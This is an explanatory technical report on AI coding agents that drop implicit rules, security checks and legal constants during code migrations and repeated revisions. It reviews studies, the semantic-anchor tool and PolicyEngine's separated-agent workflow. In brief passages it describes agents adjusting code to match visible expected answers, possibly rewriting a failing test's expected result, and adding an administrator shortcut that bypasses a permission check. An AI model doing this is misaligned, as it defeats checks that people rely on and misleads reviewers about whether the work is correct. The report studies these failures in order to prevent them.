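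The other two are filters on the lists of colours and brands, `IdCor > 0` and `IdMarca > 0`. They hide invalid records, which have an identifier of zero or less. The code doesn't explain the zero, and if a client's database contains no invalid records, the lists look the same with or without the filters. But the new system uses the old database, so any invalid brand the old screen hid could now appear in the list, where a user might choose it for a purchase.

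All three features scored 100 percent on database operations. The comparison of stored records missed the lost filters because filters affect what a user sees, not what the program saves. It could have exposed the missing deletion rule only if the scenario had included an attempt to delete a protected code.

### Why explicit checks survived

The consumption-types feature also has a rule that the agent kept. When a user enters a new code, an `If` statement looks it up, and if the code already exists, the program shows an error message and stops. Alves and colleagues call this kind of rule explicit. Implicit rules are conditions inside something else, such as an optional parameter, a setting or a database query. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) similarly uses "implicit" for requirements that a reader has to infer from default values, error handlers or links between modules. It describes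 a telecoms translation that compiled but silently dropped a 15-year-old exemption for suspended accounts.

An implicit condition is easier to overlook than an explicit check, which is a separate step with a visible purpose, because the code around the condition seems complete without it. For example, code that loads the list of brands can look finished even if the agent has left out `IdMarca > 0`.

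The location of a rule also mattered. A Visual Basic project keeps some of its code in classes, which represent things such as meters or payment methods, and some in forms, which contain the screens and the code that runs when a user clicks or types. In three of the four medium features, the rules were concentrated in well-organized classes, and the agent kept 46 of 49. In the fourth, which manages mobile devices, many of the rules were in the form, and the agent kept 6 of 12. It had access to all the files in every case. The template for the new project may have contributed. It had places for data, endpoints, models and services but apparently none for screens, so the agent could have mistaken code in a form for display code that the new version didn't need.

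Alves and colleagues also point out that the small brand feature kept only 67 percent of its rules, while the much larger feature for negotiating proposals kept 92 percent. That comparison is weaker than the percentages suggest because the counts are small: the brand feature lost two of its six rules, and the proposal feature lost one of its twelve.

The most serious loss they describe is in the purchase-request feature. If a client has turned on approval levels, the old program saves the request, e-mails the people who must approve it, and keeps it pending until they do. The new version saves every request as open and e-mails nobody. The agent dropped code that enforced company policy on who must approve a purchase.

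A misleading name can make an omission harder to notice. In the mobile-device feature, the old program updated the synchronization record if one existed and created one otherwise. The agent named the new method `UpsertDeviceSyncAsync` ("upsert" means "update or insert"), but the method only inserts, so it creates a duplicate record every time.

### How far the result can be generalized

The study covers one company's system, one agent and one model, and only two of the features were complex. It also tested only a single pass, and Alves and colleagues expect that several rounds with human feedback would preserve more. A maintainer who tried the new purchase screen would probably notice that no approval e-mail arrived, but might use the brand list for months without coming across an invalid record.

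The first author both maintains the system and graded the output. To check his judgment, a second engineer graded the same 160 rules and also found that about 69 percent had survived. The two agreed on 93 percent of the rules. Most of their disagreements were about rules the agent had only partly translated. For example, the agent had written a check that no two devices share a serial number, but the new program never called it when a user added or edited a device.

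The second engineer worked from the first author's catalogue, so this agreement can't show whether the catalogue was complete. Any rule the first author overlooked in the old code isn't among the 160. A maintainer is most likely to overlook implicit rules, so the true survival rate for those may be lower than the study suggests.

Newer models do better, but they still seldom preserve everything. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 20 migrations of whole open-source projects. In 340 of 520 attempts, the agent actually replaced the old technology. Of those 340, 58 percent passed at least 99 percent of the behaviour checks, but only 88 attempts passed them all. Six other agents then looked for remaining differences in those 88 and found some in 60 of them. Translations into another language scored an average of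 5.6 out of 100, but a single failed check reduced the score to zero, so this average isn't comparable with the 70 percent for the mall system.

One difference came from a rule the project had inherited from its language. A library written in Go accepted dates with a comma before the fraction of a second, because Go's own date function does. The translated version treated such dates as ordinary text.

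### Turning a rejected answer into a test

Alves and colleagues advise developers to state important restrictions explicitly instead of expecting the agent to infer them. For an old system, somebody has to find those restrictions first. The 12 features account for about 36,000 of the roughly 523,000 lines of code in the two modules they came from, so cataloguing the restrictions in the rest by hand would be a large job.

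An agent could draft the catalogue, but listing the rules does not ensure that the new code follows them. Ahmed and Galib had a model extract the rules from eight small invented programs before translating them. It captured 92 percent of the rules on average, yet the translated code passed only 23 percent of the tests. They used GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small, so a current agent would probably do better at both steps. Each rule still needs a test that fails if the new code ignores it.

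One procedure for collecting such tests begins with a "sketch", a short document that describes the known policy and marks what is still undecided. A coding agent writes a program from the sketch, and a reviewer tries it on one case at a time. If the program gives a wrong answer and the sketch already covers the case, the agent repairs the code. If the sketch is missing a rule or contains an incorrect one, the reviewer writes down the correct answer, the plausible wrong answer, and the reason for preferring the correct one.

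Someone with authority over the policy then accepts or rejects this proposal. If they accept it, the agent has to revise the sketch as well as the code, and it may add only the smallest general rule that the case justifies. The case becomes a test with a link to that rule. For the deletion rule in the mall system, the record might look like this:

```
Rule: protected-consumption-codes
Case: cfg_codigotr is "T1", and a user tries to delete "T1"
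Correct result: refuse
Tempting wrong result: delete it, because no meter uses it
Reason: a code named in this setting must not be deleted
Approved by: the head of billing
```

The agent sees only this case and the current sketch, code and conventions, not later cases. Before the reviewer moves on, the new program must pass this test and the earlier ones selected for regular use. A person or a capable model also compares the program's outputs with the sketch. Occasionally, the team discards the code and has the agent rebuild it from the sketch to check whether the sketch contains the policy.

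The link is useful long after the first repair. If an agent later removes the deletion check and the test fails, the agent can follow the link to read why the company wanted a refusal and who approved it. Otherwise, the agent might decide that the test is out of date and change the expected result. If the company has since changed its policy, the link also shows which test to update.

### The same output from different policies

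The record needs to state a reason because two patches can produce the same output but implement different policies. Suppose the mall's database contains brands numbered 0, 1 and 2, and an expert says that brand 0 shouldn't appear in the list. One patch restores the condition `IdMarca > 0`. Another hides every brand without a name, and brand 0 happens to have none. Both show brands 1 and 2, so a test on this list passes with either patch. If somebody later imports a brand with the number −1 and the name "Test", the first patch hides it and the second shows it.

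Because the recorded reason is that identifiers of zero or less are invalid, a reviewer can reject the second patch immediately. The reviewer could also add a test using a named brand with a negative identifier.

A test can also miss a difference in policy because it checks too little of the output. Suppose a timesheet shows six hours instead of eight. A program can add a two-hour entry or change the six to an eight. Either gives the correct total, but the employer may require changing the original entry. The procedure therefore uses two automatic checks. One confirms that the problem is fixed, and the other compares the details that the policy governs, such as whether the program added or changed an entry.

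A test can also require the program to list the rules it applied. This helps a reviewer, but it's weak evidence by itself because a program could list the correct rule without following it.

### A small trial with invented rules

The procedure's designers tried it on an invented program that recommends cat breeds, with GPT-5.4-mini as the coding agent. The first sketch covered only the owner's preferences. When an owner with a mild allergy asked for a large, fluffy and affectionate cat, the program recommended a Persian. The approved answer was a Siberian, which matched the same preferences and satisfied the invented allergy rule. In a later case, the owner's allergy status was "unknown", and the program treated this as no allergy. The approved answer was to refer the case to a person.

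Eight of 14 prepared cases exposed a missing rule in this way. The designers then compared three ways of carrying the rules forward, using 21 cases that the agent had not seen:

| What the agent worked from | New cases passed |
|---|---|
| The first sketch and all the accepted examples | 14 of 21 |
| The revised sketch, with the code rebuilt from nothing | 17 of 21 |
| The revised sketch and the existing code, repaired as needed | 16 of 21 |

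All three versions passed the eight accepted cases, so those tests could not distinguish them. The higher scores with the revised sketch suggest that written rules carry over to new cases better than examples do, but each result comes from a single run, and a difference of three cases could be due to chance. The trial had no version with ordinary, unlinked tests, so it doesn't show how much the links themselves help.

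Comparing the outputs and drafts with the sketch caught problems that the automatic checks missed. In some drafts, the agent had settled a question that the policy left open, or had dropped an existing clause. The reviewing model also made arithmetic mistakes, which the designers had to keep out of the policy.

In a separate run, the same model received the complete policy at the start and passed all 21 new cases. So if a law already states the rules, giving the agent the law makes more sense than letting it discover the rules through mistakes.

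The procedure is better suited to rules like `IdMarca > 0`, but it can recover such a rule only when a case exposes it. During a migration, the old program can supply those cases. A team could run both versions on copies of several clients' data, using each client's settings, and show an expert every difference. The expert would still have to decide which differences matter, because some of the old behaviour may be a bug.

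## Ten rounds of improvement: checks that disappear, and anchors that hold them

A translation can lose a rule in a single pass, but checks can also disappear gradually when a user repeatedly asks an agent to improve the same file and each version looks much like the last. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) followed programs through ten rounds of improvement, then built a tool that records which pieces of code must be kept.

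They used 24 short programs, half in Python and half in Java, with an average of 124 lines. The programs did jobs where security matters, such as querying a database or checking a login, and each began with working defences and a test suite. A model then revised each program ten times in response to one of four kinds of request: add features, make the code faster, make it more secure, or follow a vague instruction. That made

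24 programs × 4 kinds of request = 96 chains

for each model. Afterwards, the researchers counted vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) with Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for known bad patterns without running it.

With GPT-4o, 43.7 percent of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with. The rate was highest for requests for new features, at 52.8 percent, and was 28.6 percent even when the request was to improve security. Each of the four kinds of request should have had the same number of chains, so their rates should average 43.7 percent, but they average 41. Chen and colleagues don't explain the gap.

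The amount of code a chain changed was only weakly correlated with whether it got worse (0.07 to 0.16, depending on the kind of request). Making smaller edits may therefore do little to prevent this loss.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more models to see whether the same thing happens. This time they counted only vulnerabilities of critical or high severity, so the results aren't comparable with the 43.7 percent. They also had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code for reliability problems, such as unfinished methods.

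| Model | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities | Average change per chain | Chains with more reliability problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 10.5% | +0.13 | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | −0.01 | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | −0.13 | 46.9% |

Ten rounds of revision made some programs worse and others better, and the average number of serious vulnerabilities fell slightly for two of the three models. All four models, including GPT-4o, are old, so current agents may do less damage.

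### A scanner can't match a line that isn't there

One remedy is to run the scanner after every round and reject any change that adds a vulnerability. Chen and colleagues compared this approach with other protections, using GPT-5-Nano. They also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to look for security problems that the scanner doesn't report, such as a missing check.

| Protection | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities | Chains with more hidden losses |
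|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Model criticizes and rewrites its own code | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Scanner gate | 0% | 20.8% |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Scanner and test gates | 0% | 12.5% |
| Chen and colleagues' full tool | 0% | 2.1% |

The scanner gate stopped every increase that the scanner could count, yet hidden losses rose from 12.5 to 20.8 percent. One of the researchers' examples shows how a loss can stay hidden. A user asked the model to "simplify the code", and the model deleted a function called `validate_user_input`. The original might have looked something like this:

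```
def find_orders(customer_id):
    validate_user_input(customer_id)
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (customer_id,))
```

The question mark safely inserts a value into a database query, because the database treats the value as data and never as a command. Semgrep would warn if the program built the query by joining pieces of text. After the model deletes the middle line, the question mark is still there, so Semgrep reports nothing. But the program no longer rejects a malformed customer number before it reaches the database.

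*SPLASH* (2026) explains that scanners of this kind are good at finding dangerous code, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. In Chen and colleagues' other examples, Semgrep did not flag the change when a model made code faster by silently discarding every error, or when the model added an administrator shortcut that skipped a permission check.

This explains why the scanner gate didn't help, but not why the losses increased. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model took a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger rewrites. Their figures don't support this, because the model changed about 71,300 lines in total with the gate and 72,000 without it. The test gate, which doesn't use a scanner, also had a high rate of hidden losses. The percentages fit 96 chains per method, so the increase would be from 12 chains to 20, and some of that could be chance.

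Other tools do look for missing checks, by inferring the expected check from the surrounding code. If nine of ten pages in a web application confirm that the user owns a record before showing it, the tenth is suspect. The tool in *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) relies on such a comparison only where it has verified the norm. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes a tool that infers from an application's code what each web address should guarantee, then checks the code against those guarantees.

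Comparing a legal limit with neighbouring limits can mislead an agent. In code that sets limits of 130 percent for SNAP, 130 percent for school lunches and 150 percent for the Commodity Supplemental Food Program, the 150 looks like a mistake, although all three are correct.

### How the tool decides what to protect

Chen and colleagues' tool searches for security checks in four ways:

1. **Function names.** It looks for names that begin with `validate_`, `sanitize_` or `auth`, and records each function's name, parameters and return type.
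2. **Paths to sensitive operations.** A search by name misses a check called `isSafePath`. The tool therefore keeps a list of risky operations, such as running a database query or opening a file, and traces the calls back from each one towards the user's input. A function on that path counts as a guard if it contains a condition or can raise an error, and if the data it receives is connected to the data that reaches the risky operation.
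3. **Code patterns.** It looks for typical defensive lines, such as `raise PermissionError` or a query with question marks in it.
4. **Invariants.** An invariant is a condition that must always hold. A library lists some for each type of program, for example that every database query must use the safe form.

The tool turns each result into a semantic anchor, a machine-checkable record that a given piece of code must survive later edits. An anchor has six attributes. For the deleted function, they might be:

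```
anchor_type: function signature
selector: validate_user_input(customer_id)
lock_level: hard
priority: CRITICAL
created_iteration: 0
confidence: 0.95
```

After each edit, the tool searches for the selector. A hard lock can block an edit, while a soft lock only produces a warning. Priority has four levels, from critical to low. The last two attributes record the round in which the tool created the anchor and the tool's confidence level.

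Critical and high-priority anchors never expire. Medium ones last ten rounds and low ones five, but the count restarts while the protected code is still there, so in practice only anchors for code that is no longer there expire. If an agent needs to restructure protected code, it can ask to migrate the anchor. The tool then checks that the new code satisfies the same invariants, covers everything the old check covered and keeps a compatible interface. Migrating a critical anchor also requires evidence that the two versions are equivalent, or an extra security review.

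Under another, riskier rule, the tool lowers an anchor's priority or makes its lock soft if edits repeatedly break the anchor and the tool eventually accepts the change. This helps clear out mistaken anchors, but repeated attempts could also weaken a correct one.

### Four gates

Each new version of the program has to pass four gates:

- All the tests pass.
- Semgrep finds no more critical or high-severity vulnerabilities than before, and its risk score per 1,000 lines doesn't rise by more than a set margin.
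- The numbers of added and deleted lines stay within a budget.
- The hard anchors are intact. The tool rejects the version if a critical anchor is missing and asks for another attempt if a high-priority one is missing. For lower priorities, it only warns.

The risk score per 1,000 lines can rise when harmless tidying shortens the code. If a program shrinks from 200 lines to 100 while its total risk score stays at 2, the rate doubles from 10 to 20.

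When a version fails, another agent writes a lesson for the next attempt, such as "avoid deleting functions whose names contain validate". If the attempts run out, the tool keeps the last accepted version.

With all of this switched on, about two of 96 chains (2.1 percent) had more hidden losses at the end. The difference from the 12 chains with no protection is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the count depends on Claude Opus 4.5's judgment, and the researchers report manually confirming only their three example cases.

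They then switched parts of the tool off to see what each one contributed:

| Version | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities | Tasks completed | Rejected attempts later fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.5% | 100% | – |
| Anchors as advice only | 2.5% | 100% | – |
| Gates without anchors | 0% | 72.4% | 20.8% |
| Gates and anchors, no lessons | 0% | 66.2% | 23.2% |
| Full tool | 0% | 77.1% | 52.7% |

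The zeros are unsurprising, because the second gate rejects any change that would raise the number in that column. The lessons helped mainly by enabling the model to fix rejected work. The full tool still did not complete almost a quarter of the tasks.

This comparison leaves out hidden losses, which the anchors are meant to prevent, so it can't show how much of the improvement to 2.1 percent came from the anchors. Adding anchors to the gates raised the share of rejected attempts from 42 to 52 percent, so the anchors probably blocked changes the other gates would have allowed. The study doesn't report how many of those changes were harmful.

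### Trying the method on the 1.30

All four searches look for security checks. To see whether they would also find a legal limit, take the program that screens families for two food programmes with the same 130 percent limit:

```
FREE_LUNCH_LIMIT = 1.30

def gets_free_lunch(income, family_size):
    return income <= FREE_LUNCH_LIMIT * poverty_line(family_size)
```

The search by name finds nothing because neither name begins with `validate_`, `sanitize_` or `auth`. The search for defensive patterns also finds nothing, and the library of invariants has no category for benefits.

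Tracing back from risky operations might find the function by accident. If the function used an `if` and the program saved each decision in a database, it could count as a guard. But the anchor would record the function's name and parameters, not the number it uses.

An agent could therefore replace both limits with `FOOD_INCOME_LIMIT`, and the change would pass all four gates. The tests would still pass, the scanner would report nothing, the edit would be short and every anchor would be intact.

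A person could add an anchor by hand, but would have to choose the selector carefully. An anchor on the exact text `FREE_LUNCH_LIMIT = 1.30` would block the merger, but also the correct update when Congress changes the limit. An anchor that accepted any number after `FREE_LUNCH_LIMIT =` would block the merger and allow the update, but it would also accept 1.50 today. None of the six attributes holds a citation, so the tool can't distinguish a change in the law from a mistake. None holds a rule's start or end date either, because expiry depends on rounds of editing.

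### What might give a legal constant away

A detector for legal constants would need different clues. Five seem promising:

| Signal | Example from the food programmes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A citation nearby | A comment containing "7 U.S.C. 2014" | Proposal |
| Commit history | An old change called "New SNAP limits from October 1" | Tested on ordinary code, not on legal constants |
| A name that the law defines | `household` or `family` | Proposal |
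| A match with a published figure | 1729, the monthly limit for one person in dollars | Proposal |
| A comparison with an age, a date or money | `age >= 60` | Proposal |

Commit history can help agents with ordinary tasks. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution*, turned past pull requests into short cards that explain why each change was necessary, and linked related cards. Agents with the cards solved 72.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks on average, up from 69.2 percent. Part of that gain came from having two agents write patches and a third choose between them. With one model, adding the history raised a single agent's score from 76.4 percent to about 78 percent.

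However, these cards might not preserve a legal reason. The prompt used to write them excludes web addresses and "non-technical content", so a card would probably omit a link to a statute.

Often nobody wrote the reason down. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) read the messages, discussions and comments connected with 63 commits in five Java projects. They found the goal of 61 commits but the need for only 34. They found no mention of constraints, meaning restrictions on how the developer could make the change. A statutory limit would probably count as a constraint. The five projects are general programming tools, though, and developers of benefits software may have more reason to mention the law.

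Sun and colleagues also built a tool that uses a language model to find such explanations. It found 93 percent of the relevant sentences, but only about half of the sentences it returned were relevant. That would be good enough for a detector if a person or another model checked the results. *Lore* (2026) proposes that developers and agents record constraints and rejected alternatives in commit messages to make the search easier.

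The other signals have weaknesses. A citation is the clearest signal, but a constant that already has one needs a detector least. Matching digits would flag `FONT_SCALE = 1.30` unless the detector also required a comparison with money. An online shop's rule that orders over $50 ship free does compare money. No law fixes that rule, but it may deserve protection because it comes from company policy.

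A matching figure can also have several sources. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes how California runs SNAP under a state manual that turns federal and state requirements into detailed rules. A number in the state's SNAP software might match the statute, the federal regulation and the manual, and a programmer would need to know which to watch for changes.

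A detector could combine the signals by using the ones that take little compute to choose candidates, then querying a model about each. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) uses this approach for security. It selects functions by their names, documentation and commit history, queries a model several times about whether each one handles untrusted input or performs a sensitive operation, and takes the majority answer. For a legal constant, the question would be whether a law, policy or safety analysis fixes the value, and if so which one.

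### Asking a model which law applies

Two benchmarks from November 2025 tested the related skill of naming which article of a privacy law a piece of code violates. Both use Android apps, several of which are spyware.

Zhang, Ran and Tang (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?*, tested six models on the privacy laws of Brazil, Singapore and Canada. They combined many measures into one score between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 0.33 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst with 0.05. These scores are hard to interpret, and the paper contradicts itself, ranking GPT-4o third with 0.27 in its table but first with 0.541 in a summary.

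The same three researchers reported clearer results for the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, in *GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025), which collects 1,951 violations from 15 apps. Given only the relevant lines, the best model named a correct article first 61.6 percent of the time. Given a whole file, the best method did so 17.4 percent of the time. All the methods did badly at naming every article that a piece of code violated. The best averaged 5.75 percent on F1, a score that falls with both missed articles and false alarms.

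Even the 61.6 percent is less impressive than it looks, because one article accounts for so many of the violations. The benchmark has 887 distinct pieces of code, and 442 of its violations concern Article 6, which requires a lawful basis for using personal data. If the line-level test has the same mix, a program that always answered "Article 6" would be right about half the time. Another method had access to the benchmark's labelled examples, apparently including the ones in the test, but its first answer was a correct article for only 7.3 percent of files.

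The models are old, and more than half of the violations come from a single spyware app. The task also differs from recognizing a legal constant, because code that opens a camera without asking for consent looks suspicious by itself, while a correct income limit violates nothing and may contain no hint of its statute. Still, the large gap between the results for lines and for files suggests that an agent should ask a model about one suspicious value at a time, rather than give it a whole file and ask which laws apply.

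### Starting from the law

A tool can also start with the law and work towards the code. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tested TERE4AI, which stores the European Union's AI Act as a network of provisions and duties. The tool reads a system's documentation, identifies the system's risk category, and writes requirements that cite the Act. GPT-6 Astra wrote the requirements and Claude Opus 5.5 checked them.

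TERE4AI produced 250 requirements for two systems, a hiring tool and a program that analyses medical images. Five AI ethics experts, none of them lawyers, rated a sample of 37, and a majority rated every one highly for correctness and completeness. The experts compared each requirement only with the provisions it cited, so they would not have noticed if TERE4AI had overlooked a provision.

The tool never reads the system's code. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the hiring tool name Python files, but none of the experts opened those files. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that the link from requirement to code "remains open". They plan to study it with coding agents, which can already call TERE4AI while they work. *R2Code* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to find the code that probably implements a requirement, but for ordinary software requirements instead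 of legal ones.

For the food programmes, reliable links from law to code could expose a merger that the tests miss. Suppose the SNAP and school-lunch statutes each link to their own constant. If an agent merges the limits and updates the links, both statutes will link to `FOOD_INCOME_LIMIT`, and a simple check could flag any constant with two governing sources. School breakfasts and lunches could still share a constant without being flagged if both linked to USDA's single set of income guidelines.

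## PolicyEngine: benefit rules that carry their legal citations

PolicyEngine, an open-source program that calculates taxes and benefits, already links its legal values to their sources. Users can enter a household's details to see the taxes it owes and the benefits it can claim, or change a rule to see what a reform would do. The project history *PolicyEngine* traces the program to OpenFisca UK, which only people comfortable with programming could use. The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) says PolicyEngine is building the successor to TAXSIM, the bureau's calculator for federal and state income tax.

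Rules as code means writing laws and policies in a form that computers can apply. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a report on experiments from 2024 and 2025, notes that no US government agency made its eligibility code open source. PolicyEngine's contributors therefore have to work from statutes, regulations and state manuals instead of copying official code.

### A number with a date and a source

PolicyEngine keeps legal values out of its formulas. A formula contains the steps of a calculation, and each value the law sets goes in a separate parameter file. One such file holds SNAP's standard utility allowance, a fixed monthly amount that a state can use for a household's heating and other utility bills when it calculates benefits. Contributors extended this file in *Add comprehensive SNAP utility allowance data* (MaxGhenis, 2026), a pull request from March 2026. Shortened to one state and slightly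 simplified, it looks like this:

```
WY:
  2024-10-01: 497
  2025-10-01: 510
metadata:
  unit: USD
  reference:
    - title: USDA utility allowance table, FY2019
      href: (link to the spreadsheet)
```

`WY` is Wyoming. Each line below it gives a date and the amount that applies from then on. The `unit` field shows that the amounts are in dollars, and `reference` gives the source and a link to it. The formula looks up the value for the date of the case, so it uses $497 for March 2025 and $510 for November 2025.

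When Wyoming next changes its allowance, somebody adds a line. The formula stays the same, and the old lines remain for recalculating past cases. If the software that screens families for two food programmes worked this way, each 1.30 would have its own file with its own statutory citation. An agent that merged the two values would have to delete a citation, and a reviewer could see the deletion in the diff.

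The dates can also hide mistakes, because the program uses the latest value it can find. In an early version of the pull request, Wyoming's line for October 2025 came after the `metadata` block instead of under `WY`. The program reported no error and would have kept using $497.

A missing line has the same effect. The file has figures for the fiscal year 2019 and then none until 2022. One test had expected California's limited utility allowance, a smaller amount for households with fewer bills, to total $432 for 2021. The program had no figure for the first nine months, so it counted them as zero. After MaxGhenis added the 2019 figure of $130 a month, the expected total became

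9 × $130 + $432 = $1,602.

That is probably closer to the truth, but it assumes the allowance didn't change for two years. The file would look the same if it had changed and nobody had entered the new value.

### Separate agents for the rules and the tests

PolicyEngine uses Claude Code agents to write and check many of these rules. The October 2025 version of its plugin has 18 agents, 15 of them for the tax and benefit models. For example, a contributor can type `/encode-policy Idaho LIHEAP` to add Idaho's heating assistance program.

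One agent collects the laws and official manuals. A second uses those documents to write tests with expected answers, and a third writes the parameters and formulas. Neither the second nor the third sees the other's work (PolicyEngine, 2025). When they have finished, a reviewing agent sees both the tests and the code.

An agent that can see the expected answer may adjust its code until it produces that answer, even if it is wrong. When the agents work separately, a mistake by one shows up as a disagreement. Separation helps less when the source is ambiguous, because two copies of the same model may misread the same sentence in the same way.

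Other agents check the result. One validates citations, one looks for hard-coded numbers, and one looks for inconsistencies between programmes. PolicyEngine's review rules give this formula as an automatic failure:

```
benefit = min_(income * 0.33, 500)
```

The correct version gets both numbers from a parameter file:

```
benefit = min_(income * p.rate, p.maximum)
```

A citation to a state's website also fails. The reviewer should ask for the exact section of the law or regulation, with a link to the right page.

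The rules require a maintainer to review any pull request that renames variables across the project, even when every test passes. The stated reason is that other programs may look up a variable by its old name. The review would also give a person the chance to notice if an agent had changed `family_size` to `household_size` in the school-lunch code.

They also tell reviewers to find out why a variable exists before approving it. Illinois has its own variable for the size of a family receiving cash assistance because the state counts only certain children and parents. If an agent copies that variable for Indiana but makes it return the ordinary household size, the copy serves no purpose and the reviewer should ask for its deletion. Another instruction warns against replacing a correct pattern with a simpler but wrong one: "Trust domain-specific correctness over superficial simplicity."

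### Mistakes that passed the tests

For example, Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the pull request for utility allowances. Reviewing agents then compared its contents with official documents, enlarging the pages to read the digits. They confirmed 84 items, found seven mistakes and could not verify 12, so about 92 percent of the items they could check were correct.

Two of the mistakes were amounts for Indiana. The file gave Indiana's main allowance as $502 from October 2024, but the state's manual lists $473. The agents found no Indiana source for $502 and noticed that it matched the figure for Oregon and Washington.

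The other five concerned Alaska, which has different allowances for six regions. The code put three areas in the wrong region and left out two others. Households in the three misplaced areas would have had an allowance of $591 a month instead of $1,064.

All the tests passed. Codecov, a tool that measures how much of the code the tests run, reported that they covered every line it measured. But the only test of the formula that assigns counties to regions used Illinois, which has no regions, so the test could run the formula without checking any Alaskan assignments. After the review, contributors corrected the Indiana amounts and the three misplaced Alaskan areas, and added 11 tests for the regions.

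In another pull request, *Fix WATCA alternative maximum tax implementation* (DTrim99, 2026), the main problem was the formula. It concerns the Working Americans' Tax Cut Act, a bill that PolicyEngine models as a possible reform. The original code subtracted a cost-of-living exemption from taxable income. The bill instead limits the tax of people below a certain income to 25.5 percent of their income above the exemption. For a single person with $60,000 and an exemption of $46,000, the most they could owe would be

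0.255 × ($60,000 − $46,000) = $3,570.

The first agent review of the corrected version confirmed 13 items, found three mismatches and listed five points that the code did not fully model. The bill creates a surtax on high incomes that tax credits can't reduce. The code added the surtax before subtracting credits, so it could produce the wrong total even if every rate and threshold was correct.

PolicyEngine's team found a similar weakness when it tried Claude Code agents for policy research, an experiment it announced in October 2025 (PolicyEngine, 2025). According to a PolicyEngine draft, the task was to analyse a British carbon tax that would return its revenue to residents. *AI Enters the Picture*, a book chapter about the project, reports that the agents handled standard analyses well. But they could implement two benefits correctly and still miss how one affected the other, for example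 when Universal Credit and Housing Benefit both fall as income rises. The chapter gives no error rate, and the agents were writing analyses rather than the model's rules.

The counts from the two reviews describe drafts, so they don't show how accurate the published model is. They also depend on agents reading the documents correctly. Comparing results with an outside source can catch some mistakes that the writing and reviewing agents both make. PolicyEngine compares its results with TAXSIM and with a database of policy rules from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

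### Catala and OpenFisca

A source file in Catala, a programming language developed in France, contains each article of a statute followed by the code that implements it. The programmer can write a general rule first and add exceptions where the statute states them. A lawyer can compare each article with its code, and an agent editing a limit can see the legal text that governs it. Merging the two 1.30s would leave one article without its own value in the code. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites work in which a Catala version of French family benefits matched the official calculator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca. But Catala can't check whether the code interprets the article correctly, and someone still has to replace the text when the law changes.

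OpenFisca, the older system from which PolicyEngine grew, also separates formulas from dated parameters. *Using OpenFisca to Power Expert Systems in the Canadian Public Service* (2022) describes tying them more closely to legislation by making each section of an act a variable. If section 5 sets the eligibility rules, the program calculates a result for section 5 and can cite that section when explaining a decision. The method also adds a second copy of the logic, which calculates whether there is enough information for each conclusion to be reliable, so the program can handle incomplete applications. The two copies contain a lot of code that looks duplicated, and a coding agent that merged them would remove the check for missing information.

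### Which version of the law applies

A dated file works well when a new value applies to everyone from the same day, but utility allowances change on different days in different states. Most states change them on October 1, but Maryland does so on January 1, and Indiana used May 1 until recently. The pull request originally gave Maryland October dates. An agent that changed all the dates to October for consistency would give some households the wrong allowance for several months.

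The date of a case doesn't always determine which rule applies. Bae studied how South Korea decides whether a company is a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and other benefits. In 2015 the country introduced new limits based on revenue. A transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018, even if they exceeded the new limits.

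Two companies with the same revenue in March 2017, both above the new limit, can have different statuses. If one had qualified under the old rules and the other had not, the first is still a small or medium enterprise, but the second may not be. A program that looks up the limit for March 2017 gets the right number but may still misclassify the first company. It also needs the company's earlier status and the date the protection ends.

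Bae tested a program against 10,901 statements in which listed companies had disclosed their status. For fiscal years 2015 to 2017, it matched 83 to 86 percent of the statements without the transitional provision and 89 to 90 percent with it. The revenue limits mattered less, since applying the 2025 limits to all the earlier years changed only 3.5 percent of the decisions about company size. The statements are the companies' own assessments, so some may be wrong, but the companies wrote them independently of Bae's program.

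This kind of provision is easy to lose during a tidy-up. Korea publishes it in the addenda at the end of a decree, where it remains after it expires. An agent might leave it out because the main text seems complete, or delete its code after March 2018 because no current company needs it, even though the code is still necessary if someone disputes a decision from 2017.

Choosing the newest document can also be wrong. The US tax authority publishes many of the amounts for a tax year in the previous autumn, so a program that takes the latest document before December 2021 would find the amounts for 2022. The year matters because in Bae's sample of invented tax returns, using the previous year's law changed the tax on half of them by at least 1 percent.

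### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

Tests for this kind of software are expensive to write, because someone has to work out the correct tax or benefit for each invented household. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing two or more related cases. In *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025) give the example of two taxpayers who differ only in that one is blind. US law gives blind people a larger deduction, so

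tax(blind) ≤ tax(not blind).

A tester can check this without knowing what either person owes. If the blind taxpayer owes more, the program has a bug.

Comparing pairs misses some large errors. In their example, a single person pays 10 percent on the first $11,600 of income and 12 percent on income above that, so someone with $20,000 owes $2,168. A faulty program that applies 12 percent to all income would calculate $2,400. It would still charge people with higher incomes more tax, so a test that checks only for that would pass.

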